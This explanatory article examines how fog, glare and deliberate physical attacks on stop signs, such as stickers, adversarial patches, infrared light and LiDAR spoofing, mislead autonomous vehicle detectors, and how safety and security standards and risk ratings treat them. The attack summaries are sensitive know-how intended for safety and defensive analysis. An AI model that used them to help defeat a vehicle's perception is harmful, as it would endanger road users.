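# Assessing adversarial attacks and natural perturbations together in autonomous vehicle safety

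## How natural conditions and deliberate attacks mislead an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle steers and brakes according to what its perception system detects. In this system, cameras, laser scanners and radar supply raw data, and neural networks turn the data into a list of objects, signs and lanes. Fog, low sun, dirt on a lens or a faded sign can cause the system to make mistakes, and so can people who deliberately change the scene to mislead the software. In the car industry, safety engineers deal with the natural conditions and security engineers deal with the attacks. A joint assessment covers both in one analysis or one set of tests.

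An autonomous vehicle's detector, the network that finds objects in a camera image, gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1. The vehicle acts on a stop sign only once the sign's score passes a threshold. In the experiments in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the threshold was 0.75 and the stopping distance was 25.55 metres. On a clear day, the score might pass 0.75 when the car is still 50 metres from the sign, which leaves plenty of room to stop. In fog, scattered light reduces the sign's contrast, and the score might not pass 0.75 until the car is 20 metres away. The car would then recognise the sign correctly but stop about five and a half metres past it.

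The next day is clear, but someone altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture overnight. Although a person can still read the sign easily, the detector's score again doesn't pass 0.75 until the car is 20 metres away, and the car overshoots by the same 5.5 metres.

The 50 and 20 metres are only illustrative, but researchers have produced the second case in simulation. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports simulations in which a car approached a stop sign that was either plain or carried one of five published alterations. With the plain sign, the detection rate was 75% and the car stopped where it should. All five alterations lowered detection, and with altered signs the car braked automatically but late. *AdROD* (2026), a project on defences for object detectors, ran simulations with adversarial patches on the stop sign, which are patterns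 computed to mislead a perception model. Some runs ended with the car safely before the line, and others with it on the line or slightly over. In the worst runs, the car never confirmed the sign and did not brake for it.

### From sensor to brakes

An autonomous vehicle responds to a stop sign in four steps: sensing, perception, planning and control. A camera focuses light onto an image sensor, and a processor inside the camera turns the readings into a picture. LiDAR, a laser scanner, sends out pulses of light and times the echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves, needs no daylight and copes well with bad weather (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). Perception software uses the pixels and points to identify the stop sign and estimate its distance. It commonly also tracks objects from one image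 to the next, so a single bad frame need not do much harm. Planning software then works out a path and a speed, and control software turns these into brake pressure and steering angle.

An error early in this chain may not change how the vehicle drives. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise much attack research for stopping at the network's wrong output. Speed makes recovery harder, because a fast car collects fewer images of the sign as it approaches. If a camera takes 20 images a second, a delay of ten images lasts half a second, in which the car travels 7 metres at 50 km/h and 14 metres at 100 km/h. One of the defences in *AdROD* has this problem because it reacts only after the software has lost the sign for a set number of images, and at high speed the wait uses up braking distance.

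It also matters who is supposed to catch the error. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when needed. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over. A Level 4 vehicle must drive without human help within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself. A Level 2 driver should therefore notice the missed stop sign, but there may be nobody to notice it at Level 4.

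### Changes that nobody intended and changes that somebody made

A natural perturbation is a change in the sensor input that nobody intended. For cameras, these changes mostly involve light. Glare and low sun wash out part of the image, fog flattens the contrast, and raindrops on the lens hide whatever is behind them. LiDAR emits its own light and works at night, but fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses, which shortens its range and thins the point cloud. Mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks the beam. Another car's LiDAR can also interfere, an effect called crosstalk.

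Possenti and colleagues class all of these as environmental faults. Their other categories are hardware faults, calibration faults, software faults and combinations of several causes. They have released software that injects 94 such disturbances into camera, LiDAR and radar data. Their scheme has no separate category for deliberate interference. It also has no obvious place for a worn sign, since the sensor is working and the air is clear, but a worn sign is still a natural perturbation because it changes the input without anyone intending it to.

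An adversarial attack is a change that somebody makes to the input or the scene in order to cause a wrong output. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let *x* be the original signal, *f* the classifier or detector, and *g*ᵥ a function that applies a perturbation *v* to the signal. Then *v* is adversarial if

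*f*(*g*ᵥ(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*), subject to *D*(*g*ᵥ(*x*), *x*) < ε and *g*ᵥ(*x*) ∈ Φ.

The inequality on the left requires the output to change. *D* measures how far the altered signal is from the original, and the limit ε keeps the change small enough to preserve the information in the signal. Φ is the set of legitimate signals, which for an image means pixel values that a camera could produce. Painting a stop sign black would push *D* above ε. The definition correctly excludes this case, because a network that finds no stop sign there has made no mistake.

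Modas and colleagues separate on-signal attacks, which alter data inside the vehicle and so require access to its systems, from physical attacks, which work from outside. A physical attack can hide an object, add one that does not exist, or make the network mistake one object for another. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), researchers attacked traffic sign recognition by shining infrared light on signs, and drove a camera past them at up to 30 km/h. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the wrong output the attacker wanted, was between 79.8% and 98%.

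By 2020, Modas and colleagues could already cite attacks on LiDAR. One added false points to the point cloud and made a detector report a vehicle five metres ahead in 75% of attempts. Another used a specially shaped object that the detector missed 71% of the time, though the attackers had full knowledge of its network.

Some attacks resemble natural conditions but can be more severe. Strong light aimed at a camera overexposes the image much as a low sun does. When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera has time to adjust, but an attacker can keep changing the light so that the exposure control never settles. Tests that use only tunnels would not show how the camera responds to such an attack.

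### What the three standards cover

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's safety-related electrical and electronic systems malfunction. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's own behaviour, such as braking too late. The malfunction results from either a random hardware failure or a systematic mistake, for instance in the software. The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error as a gap between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure as a part no longer doing what it should. These definitions suit dead pixels in an image sensor but fit fog badly, because a camera in fog is working properly. The standard rates hazardous events using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to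 D, with the strictest requirements at D.

Fog comes under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF. The standard deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, either because the specification left something out or because the performance falls short. ISO calls the circumstances that expose such a shortcoming triggering conditions, and considers machine learning especially prone to them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how engineers sort driving scenarios into known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous, then try to reduce the risk from the hazardous ones. They can test a known scenario, such as a stop sign in thick fog, and change the system, but they have to find an unknown scenario before they can do either.

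ISO concedes that these shortcomings could be read as systematic faults in the sense of ISO 26262, but keeps them separate because they call for different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 proposal for bringing the two safety standards together, lists the extra effort of keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent among the drawbacks of this separation. Safety engineering therefore has a coordination problem even before security is considered.

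ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, sets requirements for managing the cybersecurity risk of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. The analysis begins with assets, which are things of value with properties worth protecting, such as integrity or availability. A threat scenario describes how an attacker could compromise such a property and cause harm. An attack is a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". The standard's method for rating risk, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), combines the severity of the harm with attack feasibility, which is how easily an attacker could succeed. The altered stop sign fits these definitions only loosely. The sign is not part of the vehicle and nobody has touched the car's electronics, so the asset has to be the car's perception function,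 and the compromised property has to be that function's integrity.

### Where attacks drop out of SOTIF

SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, by the user or by other people on the road, as well as natural conditions such as fog. ISO gives the examples of a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system and a driver who thinks the system is on when it is off.

ISO's published scope for the standard excludes "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which count as feature abuse. According to a note, foreseeable misuse does not include intentional alterations to the system's operation. The same distinction was already in the standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019).

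Safety engineers have left attacks out of their analyses on this basis. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote a complete safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for the machine learning component of a pedestrian emergency brake. They left security out of the paper because they understood the standard, then still a draft, to explicitly exclude "antagonistic attacks".

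The published wording is less clear-cut than their summary. Feature abuse covers people who use the system, such as a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the check for hands. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign is not using the car, so the sticker would have to fall under "cybersecurity threats", and it is not obvious that it does. A table in ISO's introduction assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, and hazards caused by the vehicle's surroundings, such as weather and passive infrastructure, to SOTIF. An altered stop sign belongs under SOTIF because it is passive infrastructure, and also under ISO/SAE 21434 because someone altered it as an attack. The team working on either standard could reasonably assume that the other team is handling it.

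Yan and Yin (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* that adversarial attacks should be partly a SOTIF concern. Research on attacks is usually classed as cybersecurity, they write, but malicious signs and obstacles are part of the car's operating environment and cannot be ignored. That seems right, at least for testing, because a sticker that hides stop signs from a detector reveals a weakness in the detector, whoever made the sticker. However, the scope listed for ISO's revision of the SOTIF standard, which was at working-draft stage in July 2026, still excludes cybersecurity threats.

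### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" causes part of the confusion. In security it implies a person who wants the system to fail, and Modas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial perturbations as purposefully crafted. But their formula has no term for purpose, so any small change that flips the output satisfies it, whether the change comes from an attacker, a search algorithm or a passing cloud.

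Test engineers use the word "adversarial" for worst cases that they find by search. Li and colleagues review "adversarial-based" methods, in which a learning algorithm controls the cars around the vehicle under test and searches for manoeuvres that make it fail. The resulting scenario may only involve a car that changes lanes at a bad moment, with nobody intending harm.

In its loosest usage, "adversarial" covers conditions that are merely unfavourable, such as a tree in front of a sign. Yan and Yin include ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ordinary image corruptions such as blur, snow and fog, in a table of classical adversarial attack methods. They also suggest that tests could use adversarial examples in place of bad weather and sensor failures.

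The way to estimate how likely a failure is depends on its source. Engineers can survey roads and count the signs hidden by trees. When a search algorithm finds a dangerous lane change, they know the failure can happen but not how often it would. The likelihood of an attack depends on who might want to carry one out and how hard it would be. If a manufacturer reports that adversarial testing found forty failures, those failures could be of any of these kinds. It is clearer to use "adversarial attack" only for a change somebody makes to cause a wrong output, "worst-case search" for an algorithm's search for failures, and "natural perturbation" for conditions such as a tree hiding a sign.

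Graffiti on a road sign is hard to classify. Someone sprayed the sign deliberately, so the change is hardly unintended. But the sprayer was not thinking of neural networks, and without a threat scenario there is no attack in the sense of ISO/SAE 21434. By elimination, the sign falls under SOTIF as part of the surroundings. Li and colleagues cite a known physical attack that consists of black and white stickers on a stop sign, which a passer-by could easily mistake for vandalism. An engineer who finds such a sign in a fleet's recordings cannot tell from the picture whether it is vandalism or an attack, and so cannot tell which department should handle it.

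### One failure mode or two?

ISO 26262 defines a failure mode as the manner in which an element or an item fails, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*. This definition does not depend on the cause, so the foggy sign and the altered sign produce the same failure mode, late detection of a stop sign. Security terminology is compatible with this view. The ISO/SAE definition of a weakness, a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", does not mention attackers. A weakness becomes a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it in an attack. If the detector relied too heavily on the contrast between red and white, the safety team would record a performance insufficiency and the security team would record a vulnerability, but both would be describing the same property of the network.

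There are still reasons to treat natural conditions and deliberate attacks as separate problems. Fog degrades both camera and LiDAR, while a printed patch that misleads the camera may leave the LiDAR's measurements untouched, so a second sensor helps much more against the patch than against fog. A car can also slow down when fog reduces visibility, but on a clear day nothing prompts it to slow down for an altered sign, and the attacker could choose the junction. A joint assessment is therefore partly an empirical matter of whether, when both causes expose the same weakness, a repair that works against one also works against the other, and whether a test for either would have found both problems.

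## What theory says about the link between random errors and attacks

Whether one test can find both random errors and vulnerability to attacks depends partly on geometry. If a network misreads some noisy copies of an image, it also misreads images much closer to the original, and for one kind of noise a formula gives the distance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this formula to image classifiers and argues that errors on noisy images and errors under small deliberate changes are two forms of the same phenomenon. The argument is strong for random pixel noise but much weaker for fog and stickers.

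### Errors as a region in image space

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Any change to the image moves the point. The error set, *E*, contains every point where the network gives a wrong answer.

Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness through *E*. Let *p* be the distribution of clean images and *q* a distribution of degraded ones, such as the same images with noise. Then:

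- Corruption robustness is P[*x* ∉ *E*] for *x* drawn from *q*, the probability that the network is right on a random degraded image.
- Adversarial robustness is P[*d*(*x*, *E*) > ε] for *x* drawn from *p*, the probability that no error lies within distance ε of a random clean image.

The first depends on how much of the degraded distribution lies in *E*, and the second on how close *E* is to clean images. Both definitions assume that altering an image does not change the right answer, so a noisy stop sign is still a stop sign.

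Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness could in principle be almost unrelated. A very thin region of errors that reached almost to the clean image would hardly affect corruption robustness but would ruin adversarial robustness.

### A plane cutting a sphere

The simplest error set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, which is what a linear classifier has. Take a correctly classified image *x*₀ and add Gaussian noise, meaning that each of its values shifts by a separate random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If the boundary is at distance *d*, the error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds *d*:

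μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), and therefore *d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below 50%.

In the paper's worked example, σ is 0.1 and the network gets 1% of noisy images wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy image is σ√*n* = 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original, because the noise changes all 3,072 values at once. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

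The noisy images lie near the surface of a sphere of radius 5.54 around the clean image, and the boundary is a plane that cuts off a cap. On a three-dimensional sphere, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface is 98% of the way out from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, so the plane that cuts off 1% is only about 4% of the way out.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger set with a thousand classes. For each test image they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, noise of typical size 31.4 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula then predicts a poodle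 error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error can be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

More recent measurements support part of this picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The boundary stayed close in all of them, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets or sharp spikes. They also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, flattens the boundary. A flatter boundary should fit the half-space formula better, but in Ford and colleagues' experiments the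 adversarially trained network departed from the formula more than the others did, with errors further away than it predicts.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A second result does without the flat boundary. Let *E* have any shape, and let μ be the probability, below one half, that a noisy version of *x*₀ falls in it. Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

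ε* ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when *E* is a half-space. The reason is that if every region with the same probability μ expands outwards by the same margin ε, the half-space gains the least. Any other region ends up with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), and setting this expression to one half gives the bound.

The inequality is already a joint measure of random errors and attacks. Its right side comes from a test with random noise and sets a ceiling on its left side, which is the size of the smallest successful attack on a typical noisy image. An engineer could therefore find this ceiling without attacking the network or looking inside it. For σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the ceilings are as follows.

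| Error rate in noise | −Φ⁻¹(μ) | Highest possible median distance to an error | Typical noise size divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 | 43 |

Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, raises the ceiling on the median distance by a factor of only 2.4. The full inequality also covers more than the median. At a 1% error rate, at least 99% of noisy images have an error within a distance of 0.47. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5, which is too low for any test campaign to confirm by sampling.

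This inequality uses the distance from the noisy image rather than the clean one. That is arguably the better choice for a vehicle, since every frame from a real camera contains some noise.

Ford and colleagues compared real networks with the ceiling by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searching for the error nearest to each copy. In all five networks, these errors were already about as far away as the network's error rate in noise allowed, so moving them much further away would require the network to make fewer mistakes in noise.

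### Why passing a noise test proves little

A high error rate in noise proves that small attacks exist, but small attacks may still exist when the error rate is low, because the inequality sets no minimum distance.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show that testing with random noise can badly understate a classifier's vulnerability to attack. They trained small networks to tell pairs of German traffic signs apart, with a typical accuracy of 98.5%. A small deliberate change could fool the networks on 77% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. When the random changes were up to twice the size of the successful attack, at least one caused an error on 0.36% of the images. The figure rose to 5.1% at up to five times the size and 36% at up to ten times.

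The geometry is similar to that in Ford and colleagues' finding, although the result looks like the opposite. These images have *n* = 2,700 dimensions, and the half-space formula gives a 1% error rate only when the noise is about 22 times as large as the distance to the boundary. Noise only five times that distance should almost never cause an error. For a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues prove that the probability is at most ½(1 − 1/5²)^(*n*/2), which is below 10⁻²⁴ here. The 5.1% is therefore surprisingly high. Either the boundaries bend towards some images, or the attack missed even closer errors.

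The gap widens with resolution. A full-HD colour frame has about 6.2 million values. If the half-space formula held for such a frame, noise that caused 1% errors would be roughly 1,070 times larger than the smallest successful attack. A road test with ordinary sensor noise could easily show no errors.

Noise tests do have one use in security work, as a quick first check on defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. The defences had only made errors harder for the standard attack search to find. A noise test does not rely on that search, so it could have raised doubts about these defences early.

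### What training against attacks does to fog

If attacks and noise expose the same errors, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 15 image corruptions at five severity levels. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on attacked images and one trained on images with Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1). The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels except in the last two rows.

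| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Fog, most severe level | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, most severe level | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Both methods raised average accuracy across the whole benchmark from 76.3% to about 81%, but they seriously reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast, conditions that matter for driving. A developer who hardened a detector this way and tested it only with attacks and noise could release a car whose detector performs worse in fog than the old one.

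*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the loss in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail and low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness. Gaussian noise has a larger share of its energy in the high frequencies than natural images do. Both kinds of training teach the network to ignore fine detail and rely on the gradual changes, which fog and low contrast alter most. When Yin and colleagues added noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the two hardened ones.

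But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that fine-tuning on images with altered contrast, another low-frequency change, improved accuracy in fog, frost and changed brightness. A plausible reason for the difference is that fog, like a contrast change, flattens the contrast already in the scene, while noise adds a new pattern.

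The most extensive recent comparison is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 229 networks and seven datasets. In its CIFAR-10 example, the share of correct answers that survived fairly strong uniform noise was 47% after ordinary training, 70% after training on noise and 95% after a standard form of adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network kept 46% accuracy and the other two had none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also makes networks robust to noise, but that training on noise does not generally make them robust to attacks.

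The drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images, which was 84% for the adversarially trained network and 94% for the noise-trained one. The survival figures don't reflect this because they leave out images that a network gets wrong even without noise. Multiplying clean accuracy by the survival rate under mild noise gives about 93% of all images right for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. The comparison used only random pixel noise, so the finding of "free" robustness does not extend to fog.

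Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improves resistance to attacks, which seems to contradict the score of zero that Zhang and colleagues reported. However, that score counts the images that withstood an attack of a fixed size, and noise training can move errors further from an image while leaving them within that attack's range.

As a compromise, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training a network to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this type that focuses on the worst of a random sample of perturbations. Accuracy was 33% under one common attack and 0% under stronger ones.

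*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using traffic signs in bad weather. In the heaviest rain, an ordinary network classified 57.9% of signs correctly and an adversarially trained one 54.0%. Networks trained on rain from a generative model with adjustable settings reached 59.2% when the settings were chosen at random and 62.8% when a search picked the settings that caused the largest errors. With milder training rain, these figures rose to 66.1% and 70.2%. In snow, random settings did as well as the search. Worst-case search can therefore help against weather, provided it searches through weather conditions rather than arbitrary pixel changes. The networks were small and the signs only 32 pixels wide, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a car's detector.

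The link can also fail for noise itself. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network resisted small changes but was less accurate than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%). It had apparently learned to force each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

### Fog and stickers fall outside the theorem

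The isoperimetric inequality holds because Gaussian noise spreads in every direction around an image. Fog varies in only a few ways, such as its thickness and colour. If fog gradually thickens over one photograph of a stop sign, the image traces a curve through image space. The network might fail on the last tenth of this curve, where the fog is thickest, but the theorem doesn't imply that the rest of the curve is near an error. Putting a 10% error rate in fog into the formula would therefore give a meaningless number.

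Other theorems use the distribution of the images themselves instead of added noise. If the images of a class spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, almost all of them must lie close to an error or to another class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real classes spread this widely, using the same pictures at several resolutions. The share of the space that the classes occupy shrank exponentially as resolution rose, which breaks the theorems' assumption. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats such theorems as a warning about geometry and not as proof that robustness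 on real images is impossible. Ford and colleagues' bound avoids this difficulty because the tester adds the noise and so knows its distribution exactly.

A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, while the theory concerns small changes spread over the whole image. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) partly addresses this difference by studying an attacker who can choose the worst change, but only within a randomly chosen set of directions. For a flat boundary, an attacker who controls *m* of *n* dimensions typically needs a change √(*n*/*m*) times as large as one who controls them all. In the earlier example, an attacker limited to an 8-by-8 square, a sixteenth of the image, would need a change of about 0.93 instead of 0.23. That is roughly 0.07 for each value in the square, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a printed patch can easily change pixels by more.

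This makes it unsurprising that patches work, but it does not predict whether any real patch will. A patch covers a fixed square of the image, not a random set of directions, and its pattern has to survive printing, distance and changing light. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formally distinguishes whether an error lies within reach of the permitted changes from whether a particular attack procedure can reach it. The theory is purely mathematical and gives no figures for real networks, but the distinction matters in practice because a short distance to an error in image space is weak evidence of attack feasibility in the sense of ISO/SAE 21434.

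### Adversarial errors on easy images

Even where noise and attacks exploit the same errors, ordinary testing may find different ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this by training a network to classify whether a curve in a computer-generated drawing crossed itself. Because they generated the curves themselves, they could produce 66 million correctly labelled training images and estimate how far any curve was from the true boundary, where a slight change of shape creates or removes a crossing.

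The network reached 98.75% accuracy, and its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. About 53% of the misclassified curves were very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. An attack on the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86% with changes that were very hard to see, and it worked about as well on easy curves as on hard ones. Many of the adversarial errors were obvious mistakes that no person would make, so they differed in kind from the ordinary errors.

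Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to images that the drawing program could itself produce. Accuracy fell only to 94.8%, and the errors were again mostly on hard curves. Training on noisy images had a similar effect, raising accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. This supports Ford and colleagues' link between noise and attacks, and suggests that the ordinary network failed because the attack used images unlike any it had been trained on.

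Noise training probably would not work as well on the road. Ford and colleagues saw much smaller gains on photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of their drawings and scaled up the attack to match, accuracy after noise training fell to 88.52%. They expect even a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would leave networks open to attack.

For road signs, the equivalent of a hard curve is a sign half hidden by a branch or barely visible in fog. Safety engineers collect such scenes because they expect a detector to fail on them. If road images behave like the drawings, an attack could succeed just as well on a clean, well-lit sign, which a test set of difficult scenes would leave out.

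## Rating hazards and threats in one risk analysis

Engineers use a risk analysis to decide which failures to design and test against, usually long before they have a finished detector to test. HARA, the method safety engineers use, and TARA, the method security engineers use, both consider how much harm a failure could do and how likely it is. HARA measures likelihood by how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, while TARA measures it by how easily an attacker could cause the failure. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two methods in one workflow for perception networks. The workflow is valuable because it makes both teams look at the same weaknesses, but its ratings are hard to trust and even harder to compare.

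### How HARA arrives at an ASIL

HARA starts from a vehicle function and the ways it can malfunction. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, applied it to lane centring, steering and brakes for the US road safety regulator. They listed the situations a car would meet over its lifetime (201 of them for the brakes) and rated the hazards on three scales:

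- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). One method in ISO 26262 assigns S3 when there is more than a 10% chance of an injury in the top two grades of a standard medical scale.
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and describes how likely the car is to be in the situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and describes whether the driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm.

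A table in the standard converts the three classes into an ASIL. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), ASIL D applies to events whose class numbers add up to 10, the highest possible sum. For classes of 1 and above, the rest of the table also follows the sum, so 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums are rated QM (quality management), which means the standard sets no ASIL and ordinary quality control is enough.

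Trapp (2025) rates the hazard of a cruise control accelerating unintentionally. When the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing in a city, the ratings are S2, E4 and C3, which add up to 9 and give ASIL C. On a motorway, they are S3, E4 and C1, which give ASIL B. The safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent such acceleration, takes the stricter level, ASIL C.

To rate exposure, the analyst assumes that the malfunction happens and considers only how often the car would be in a situation where it mattered. The German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes tables of exposure classes for common situations. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the analyst also has to ignore the function's internal safety mechanisms and choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt.

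Controllability depends heavily on the level of automation. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance for Levels 4 and 5, where the car may not have a steering wheel, so Brewer and colleagues assumed C3 for both. They rated Level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with a distracted one. In simulator studies they cite, people braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual after a period of automated driving. At 50 km/h, the car travels an extra 11 to 21 metres in that time before it begins to slow.

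### How TARA arrives at a risk value

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the steps of a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The analyst identifies the assets, describes the threat scenarios, rates the impact of the damage, traces the paths an attacker could take and rates how feasible each path is. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

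Impact has four levels, from negligible to severe, and covers safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. The safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), so the two methods already share a measure of harm. Feasibility also has four levels. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the analyst can use the rating of the easiest one. The matrix below, from *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), gives the risk value for each combination of impact and feasibility.

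| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a way to rate attack feasibility, but an annex gives three examples. The simplest is based only on where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent position, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

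Another approach adapts the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for software flaws. The score is 8.22 times the product of four weights, for the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and any action it needs from a user. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can score no more than 0.91, because the weight for physical access is 0.20 and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556. Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under either of these approaches, a physical attack that could kill someone gets a risk value of 2, however easy it is.

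The third approach, called attack potential, adds up points for the effort involved:

| Factor | Points, from least to most effort |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
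| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

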